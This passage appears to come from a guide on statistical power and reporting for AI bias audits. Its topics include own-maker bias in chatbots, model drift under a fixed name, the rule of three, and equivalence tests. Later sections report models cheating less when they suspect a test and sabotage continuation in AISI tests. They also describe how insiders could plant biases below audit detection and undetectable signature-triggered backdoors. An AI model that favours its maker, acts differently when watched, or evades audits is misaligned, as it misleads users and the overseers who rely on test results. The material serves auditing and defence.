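| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

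The first four results remain significant after correction for seven tests, with p-values below 0.00001. The other three are also informative because their intervals exclude a bias as large as OpenAI's. This precision required thousands of responses per company. For example, Anthropic's three models gave roughly 2,300 answers about Anthropic and another 2,300 about other companies.

Finke and Casper tested two other explanations. One was that models might distrust stories that broke after their training ended. Anthropic's models expressed doubts about whether a story was real in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies, but adjusting for each model's training cutoff only changed Anthropic's result from 0.047 to 0.045. Finke and Casper also found no sign that the judge models favoured their own makers.

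The intervals apply better to these stories than to future ones. The automated search found only 10 suitable stories about DeepSeek and 2 about Alibaba, so the researchers added 5 DeepSeek stories and 10 Alibaba stories by hand. Collecting more answers about the same stories would narrow the intervals but would not show how the models would treat a new scandal.

The measure is also relative. It shows that Grok, xAI's model, treats xAI's controversies more favorably than other companies' models do, but it does not show which models are fair. If the other models were unusually harsh on xAI, a neutral Grok would look biased. Using models from six other companies reduces this risk but does not remove it.

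At each of the four companies with a significant bias, the newest and most capable model had the smallest bias. Finke and Casper suggest that models may be becoming less biased or better at recognising tests, or that the pattern may be a coincidence. The evidence for a trend is weak, because the newest OpenAI model's bias was only 0.001 smaller than the next smallest, and the newest xAI model tied with another to three decimal places.

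### Investment advice, careers and grading

*Value Leakage* reports several other tests of own-maker bias. In one, a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

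A critic reanalysed the published data for Claude Opus 4.8 and raised two objections, the first about the wording of the question. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied by a factor of about five across the three versions used. The gap is highly statistically significant if only those three versions matter, but if they are a sample of the ways a user might ask, there are in effect only three observations and the p-value is about 0.15. The researchers accepted that three versions are hardly better than one for generalising to other wordings, and that 20 would have made more sense.

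The critic's second objection was about the comparison model, Gemini, which also gave its lowest probability when the user mentioned Anthropic. This shift was large enough to account for most of Claude's, so perhaps models simply rate Anthropic as a safer investment. The researchers replied that Gemini's reasoning explicitly weighs each company's prospects, which explains its results but not Claude's. They also argued that this explanation is less plausible for their other tests.

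The result of the careers test is harder to explain away. In this test, a user with an interesting job has a better-paid but duller offer from another company and asks for relevant research. A paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful appeared in 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Detecting a gap that large with 80% power takes about 25 answers in each condition. The researchers singled out this paper as an example, but all the Claude models they tested showed the same tilt in their overall scores. GPT models showed no tilt, and Gemini leaned slightly the other way.

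In the grading test, a coding agent chose the best of four answers to each question. The same model wrote all four, but they were labelled at random as the work of different models, so differences in quality could not systematically favor any label. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. With 250 sessions of ten questions each, that gap is about seven standard errors if every choice is independent. If all ten choices in a session always agreed, the gap would still be 2.2 standard errors.

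OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured the GPT-4o label on everyday questions but treated the two labels equally on proofs. The two agents favoured different labels on everyday questions, so a shared belief that one labelled model is better cannot explain the whole pattern.

Auditors can also compare a model's preferences with an outside measure of quality. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an evidence review credited to ChatGPT, describes an audit in which Rustom Dubash and Sorelle Friedler asked AI assistants to rank models. On average, the assistants ranked models from their own company about 0.2 places higher than benchmark scores predicted. The benchmarks may miss qualities that users value, so some of this advantage could be deserved.

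The same review mentions a study by Michael Conklin that found no systematic self-interest in 26 measurements. If each measurement shows only whether an answer leans for or against the model's maker, a sample this small has 80% power to detect a bias only when the true split is about 78:22 or more lopsided.

### The same model name a year later

An audit describes a model on the day of the test, but companies may rely on the result for much longer. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a model's biases stay the same for that long. In 248,400 calls over 13 months, models from five providers decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. The founders differed only in their names, pronouns and universities.

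Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini then sent identical prompts to the same dated model name. The premium for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The premium for French names over white American ones, which had been 0.30, disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after correction when Facchini treated the names as the units of analysis.

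This is because each round had 5,400 calls but only 36 founder names, six for each origin, and repeating a name does not average out the model's reaction to that particular name. The table shows, in standard deviations, the smallest changes the study could detect with 80% power.

| Effect | Observed change | Detectable, counting calls | Detectable, counting names | Counting names, corrected for nine tests |
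|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Female founder | +0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| French name | −0.30 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.34–0.47 |
| Chinese university | +0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The joint result is suggestive but not conclusive, because Facchini developed the hypothesis after collecting both rounds of data, and a joint test of nine effects with only 36 names can produce p-values that are too low. Facchini also has no record from 2025 of which model answered. If the change is real, OpenAI may have altered how it runs the model or replaced it with another model under the same name, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

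Some of the change could also be ordinary variation between runs. Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second round, and GPT-4.1's results did not change detectably. For four of the nine effects, including the elite and French premiums, the change over a year was at least four times as large as the change over five weeks. For three others, the two changes were of similar size. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a significant change even after correction. With only one repeat per model, Facchini cannot say how unusual such a rise is.

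Detecting a change between two audits takes about twice as many probe pairs in each audit as detecting a bias of the same size in a single audit, because both audits contribute noise, as happens with a comparison model.

A bias can also move to an outcome that the auditor does not measure. When DeepSeek's V4 model replaced V3.1, the gap in the average amount offered to funded founders from elite universities and those from other universities fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. But the gap in the share of founders who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who recorded only those amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

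The elite premium appeared in every model Facchini tested, in every round. An auditor who used one of these models as a baseline for another would have subtracted most of the premium.

Many audits, including Facchini's, reach the model through an API, the interface for software developers, while most consumers use a chatbot. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, an audit of 1,536 answers to shopping questions. On average, the websites that the API and the chatbot drew on overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a question. To learn whether shoppers receive biased advice, auditors therefore have to test the chatbot itself with repeated questions, even though collecting answers there is slower.

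## What an audit that finds nothing can rule out

A non-significant result in a bias audit does not by itself justify calling a model unbiased, because a weak audit of a biased model usually produces the same result. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a clinical trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

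Several negative results may be no more conclusive than one. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five had significant results, but the combined data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. In *Replication of null results* (2024), Pawel, Heyard and colleagues criticise replication projects that counted two non-significant studies of the same question as a success, since anyone can achieve that with small enough samples. If two vendor audits each have 24% power, both will miss a favoured vendor 58% of the time.

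### Power calculated after the audit

After a negative result, calculating an audit's power from the effect it observed adds no information beyond the p-value, which completely determines the answer (University of Virginia Library, *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful*). A p-value of 0.05 always gives an "observed power" of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.30 gives about 18%. Every non-significant result therefore looks underpowered, whether the auditor sent 50 probe pairs or 50,000. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) calls this approach fundamentally flawed. *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (Replication Index, 2016) defends other uses of observed effect sizes but agrees that this calculation is often uninformative for a single test.

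The auditor should calculate power for an effect size chosen without looking at the results, such as the smallest bias that would matter to the purchasing department. The 157-pair vendor audit has 80% power to detect a 10-point bias and 9% power to detect a 2-point bias, regardless of its results.

Power describes the audit's design, so the auditor needs other tools to interpret the data. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests for showing that any effect is too small to matter, and Bayes factors for weighing the evidence for no effect at all.

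### The rule of three

Some misbehavior is so distinctive that an unbiased model would never produce it, and the auditor can simply count how often it appears. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent probes all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after zero events:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an audit finds no misbehavior in n probes, it can rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Zero events in 30 probes leave a rate of up to 10% possible, and zero in 3,000 leave a rate of up to 0.1%. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

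Even a low upper bound on the rate of misbehavior can allow many incidents. A model that misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations will do so about 1,000 times in a million. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models acting as research agents would continue an attempt at sabotage. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. If a test like this used 100 independent scenarios, finding no sabotage would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

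Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such results to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they checked for side effects. The thoroughness of a model audit depends partly on the judge. If the judge recognises only half of the disloyal answers, zero detections in 3,000 probes leave a rate of up to 0.2% possible, instead of 0.1%.

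The probes must also be independent. Lamerton and Roger's 3,150 completions without a detection came from only 150 prompts. If repeating a prompt always gives the same result, the upper bound is 2% of such prompts rather than 0.1%.

### Confidence intervals and equivalence tests

When a bias shifts ordinary decisions, the auditor has to compare names, and a confidence interval shows which effect sizes remain plausible. With 157 pairs at 20% discordance, the 95% interval extends 7 points on either side of the observed difference. If the auditor observed no difference, the result would still be compatible with a bias of 4.4 points, the size of DeepSeek-V3.1's triage bias. With 3,920 pairs, the interval extends only 1.4 points on either side.

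An equivalence test turns this into a yes-or-no decision. Before the audit, the auditor fixes a margin, the largest acceptable bias in either direction. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the bias is below the upper limit of the margin and one for whether it is above the lower limit. If both are significant at the 5% level, the auditor can claim that the bias lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

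If the model is in fact unbiased, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

pairs = (1.645 + 1.28)² × discordance rate ÷ margin²

| Effect size or margin | Pairs to detect a bias of this size | Pairs to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 157 | 171 |
| 5 points | 628 | 685 |
| 2 points | 3,920 | 4,280 |
| 1 point | 15,700 | 17,100 |

The table assumes one vendor and 20% discordance. A small real bias makes the test harder to pass. If the true bias is 1 point, showing that it is below 2 points takes about 12,400 pairs instead of 4,280.

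An auditor testing 200 vendors can claim that all of them lie within the margin if each one passes its own test at the 5% level. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because if any vendor lies outside the margin, its test would pass at most 5% of the time. But any of the 200 tests could fail by chance, even if the model has no bias. For an unbiased model to have an 80% chance of passing all of them with a 10-point margin, the audit needs about 480 pairs per vendor, or 96,000 in total.

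### Claims of equivalence without a margin

Companies that release compressed models, whose weights take up less memory, often describe the loss of quality as negligible. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated in advance how much loss would count as negligible, and none came with the item-by-item results a reader would need to check the claim. Ten gave no number for the claimed equivalence.

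Small samples were a lesser problem. Five claims gave too little information to assess. When Singh applied a 2-point margin to the other 11, ten had enough test items by his formula, and whether the eleventh did depended on the assumed discordance rate. But his formula is too lenient because it allows each of the two one-sided tests a 20% chance of failing. When the models are equal, the chance of passing both is therefore 60% instead of the stated 80%. Correcting this raises every required sample by 39%, which could mean that some of the ten had too few items.

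Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In about 71% of them, the data were insufficient to show either a difference or equivalence within 2 points. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, recommend calling a result "underpowered" rather than "unbiased" when an audit shows neither a bias nor its absence. They studied audits that train a classifier to find demographic information in a model's internal activations. The classifier was nearly perfect when every sentence mentioned a demographic attribute, but much weaker when few did. They derive the smallest share of sentences that must mention an attribute for an audit to detect anything, and this share shrinks with the square root of the sample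 size. Below that share, a negative result provides no information about the model.

### How much a negative result should change the auditor's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a negative result lowers the probability of a bias:

probability after = prior × (1 − power) ÷ [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false alarm rate)]

Suppose the probability of bias before the audit (the prior) is 10% and the false alarm rate is 5%. If the audit has 80% power, a negative result lowers the probability of bias to about 2%. If it has 15% power, a negative result lowers the probability only to about 9%.

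The power in this formula must account for uncertainty about whether the prompts meet the activation condition. Suppose the auditor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the test bids meet it, and the audit has 80% power if they do. The overall power is then about 43%, and a negative result lowers the probability of bias from 10% to 6%. Even with unlimited probes of the same kind, a negative result would lower that probability only to about 5%.

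The exact counts carry more information than the verdict. An audit with 30 discordant pairs reports a bias only if the split is at least 21:9, so 15:15 and 20:10 are both negative results. If the prior probability that the model favours a vendor 75:25 is 10%, a 15:15 split lowers it to about 0.15%, because that split is about 75 times as likely for a clean vendor. A 20:10 split raises the probability from 10% to 27%, because it is 3.2 times as likely for a favoured vendor.

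The ratio of these likelihoods is a Bayes factor. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* treats a factor below 1/3 as evidence of no effect and a factor near 1 as inconclusive. A Bayes factor compares specific hypotheses, so the 15:15 split is strong evidence against a 10-point bias but almost no evidence against a 1-point bias.

### Positive results from weak audits

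As Card and colleagues warned, small samples exaggerate the effects that reach significance. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose calculating the size of that exaggeration and how often a significant result will have the wrong sign. They recommend doing this both before and after the data are collected. The assumed effect size comes from outside the data, so calculating afterwards avoids the mistake that Hoenig and Heisey criticise.

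For the vendor audit with 157 pairs at 20% discordance, the normal approximation gives:

| True bias | Power | Average size of a significant result | Exaggeration | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80% | 11.2 points | 1.1 times | almost none |
| 4 points | 20% | 9.0 | 2.2 times | 0.5% |
| 2 points | 9% | 8.6 | 4.3 times | 7% |
| 1 point | 6% | 8.4 | 8.4 times | 21% |

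The average significant result is nearly the same in the last three rows, so an 8-point estimate from a weak audit is little guide to the bias's true size. If the true bias is 1 point, one in five significant results will indicate that the model disfavours a vendor it actually favours.

### What the bounds leave out

Statistical bounds apply only to the kind of probes the auditor sent. If 200 vendors drawn at random from 10,000 are all clean, the rule of three still allows up to 1.5% of the list, or 150 vendors, to be favoured. The audit sets no limit on the size of a bias that appears only in circumstances no prompt reproduced. The result also doesn't automatically carry over to later versions of the model, or even to a model offered under the same name a year later.

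A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, a suspicion researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

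If a model suspected a test in 96% of probes and hid its bias each time, a 10-point bias would shrink to 0.4 points in the data. The auditor would need 625 times as many pairs to detect it. But a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, and the evidence on how behavior changes is mixed.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 37 open-weight models, treats good behavior in tests as an optimistic estimate of behavior in use.

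peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small, and peralice calls it very tentative.

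Paired bias audits have some protection, because the auditor submits each bid separately and nothing in the model's input shows that an identical bid exists under another name. If Hsu and Arnesen's result extends to bias audits, hiding a test's purpose matters more than hiding that it is a test. The auditor can also choose half the pairs at random, add a line to them announcing a test, and check whether the measured bias changes. This check fails if the model already responds to every probe as a possible test.

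Reading the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed at most 6-minute problems. A model with this ability might also recognise a test without writing that down. Even when a model does voice suspicion, this can prevent an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion so often.

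When a model suspects it is being tested, the effect on its answers matters more to an auditor than how often the suspicion arises. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema argues that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives much more information about the frequency than about the effect.

### Staying below a published limit

Someone who plants a bias can design it to evade the audit, whereas an accidental bias would evade it only by chance. Suppose an insider knows that the 200-vendor audit uses 405 pairs per vendor and has 80% power to detect a 10-point bias. If the insider sets the bias at 2 points, the audit has a 0.3% chance of flagging each favoured vendor and about a 1% chance of flagging at least one of the four. The insider could also keep the bias at 10 points but limit it to circumstances that the audit does not cover.

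A 2-point bias can still be valuable. If the model screens a million bids a year from the favoured vendors, it will shortlist them about 20,000 extra times. The damage grows with the number of decisions, while the audit's precision depends only on the number of probes. Suppose the purchasing department would tolerate at most 1,000 wrongly awarded shortlist places per million decisions. The margin is then 0.1 points, and ruling out a larger bias for one vendor takes about 1.7 million pairs, or $17,000 in calls.

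Unpredictable audits are harder to evade. With the same 81,000 pairs, the auditor could secretly pick 20 vendors at random and test each with 4,050 pairs. The chance of catching at least one of the four vendors with a 2-point bias rises from about 1% to 16%. But for a 10-point bias, the chance falls from nearly 100% to 35%, because the random sample often includes none of the four. An auditor worried about both sizes of bias could split the pairs between the two designs and keep the split secret.

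Keeping the prompts secret helps because an insider who knew the exact bids could train the model to treat them fairly. The auditor can draw new bids for each audit and still publish the sample size and the minimum detectable effect.

### Backdoors that no feasible number of probes can find

For some planted behaviors, a larger sample is of no practical help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

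By the theorem, an auditor who can question both the original model and the altered one has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ, because finding one would require forging a digital signature. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the finished model, that the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, and that the auditor's computing power is limited. It also assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Nobody has proved this, but much of internet security depends on it.

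Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor who can inspect the whole model and its training data. Their proofs apply to particular simple kinds of network under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems, and do not cover today's language models.

A larger budget can overcome a sampling limit, but it won't let an auditor trigger misbehavior that requires a valid digital signature, because forging a signature of standard strength takes roughly 2¹²⁸ operations, far more than any auditor could perform. The rule of three still holds for such a model, since ordinary prompts almost never contain a valid signature, but it bounds only how often the misbehavior appears in ordinary use. Whoever holds the signing key can trigger it at will.

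The theorem therefore does not show that a bias affecting ordinary users can escape detection. Shoppers' questions contain no signature, so if a model steers shoppers toward one brand, an auditor who asks similar questions can observe it. In the purchasing example, though, a dishonest vendor could hide a signature in its own bids, and an auditor who tested only invented bids would never find it. An auditor with the vendor's real bids could resend them with one irrelevant character changed, which would invalidate the signature, and see whether the decision flips.

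### How to report a negative result

Singh proposes that anyone claiming equivalence state a margin, test the paired results against it, report the discordance rate beside the net difference, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the item-by-item results. Publishing the prompts from a bias audit would help anyone trying to evade the next audit, so an independent reviewer could hold them instead.

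Readers also need to know what access the auditor had and who controlled publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose both at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They say that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

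Auditors who find nothing should make a separate claim about each kind of problem, because the evidence differs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that severe misalignment pervading a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and its listed limitations include the possibility that such forms are harder to find than expected.

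For the 200-vendor example, with invented results, a negative report could read:

> In November 2026, the auditor tested whether the purchasing model, with the version and instructions then in service, favours or disfavours any of 200 listed vendors. For each vendor, the auditor sent 500 different bids twice, once under the vendor's name and once under a control's. The model's two answers differed in 20% of the 100,000 pairs. No vendor showed a significant difference at the 0.00025 level, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The largest observed difference was 5.8 points. All 200 of the 90% confidence intervals lay within the 10-point margin fixed before the audit, so at a 5% error rate the results rule out an average bias of 10 points or more for any listed vendor on bids of this kind. Smaller biases remain possible. The audit had an 80% chance of flagging a vendor with a 9-point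 bias, a 12% chance at 5 points and less than a 1% chance at 2 points. Only 25 of the 500 bids were for contracts above €1 million, too few to rule out favouritism limited to such contracts. The results do not cover unlisted vendors, later versions of the model, hidden codes in vendors' own documents, or a model that recognises test bids and treats them differently. An independent reviewer holds all the bids and answers. The purchasing department paid for the audit but had no power to change or block this statement.
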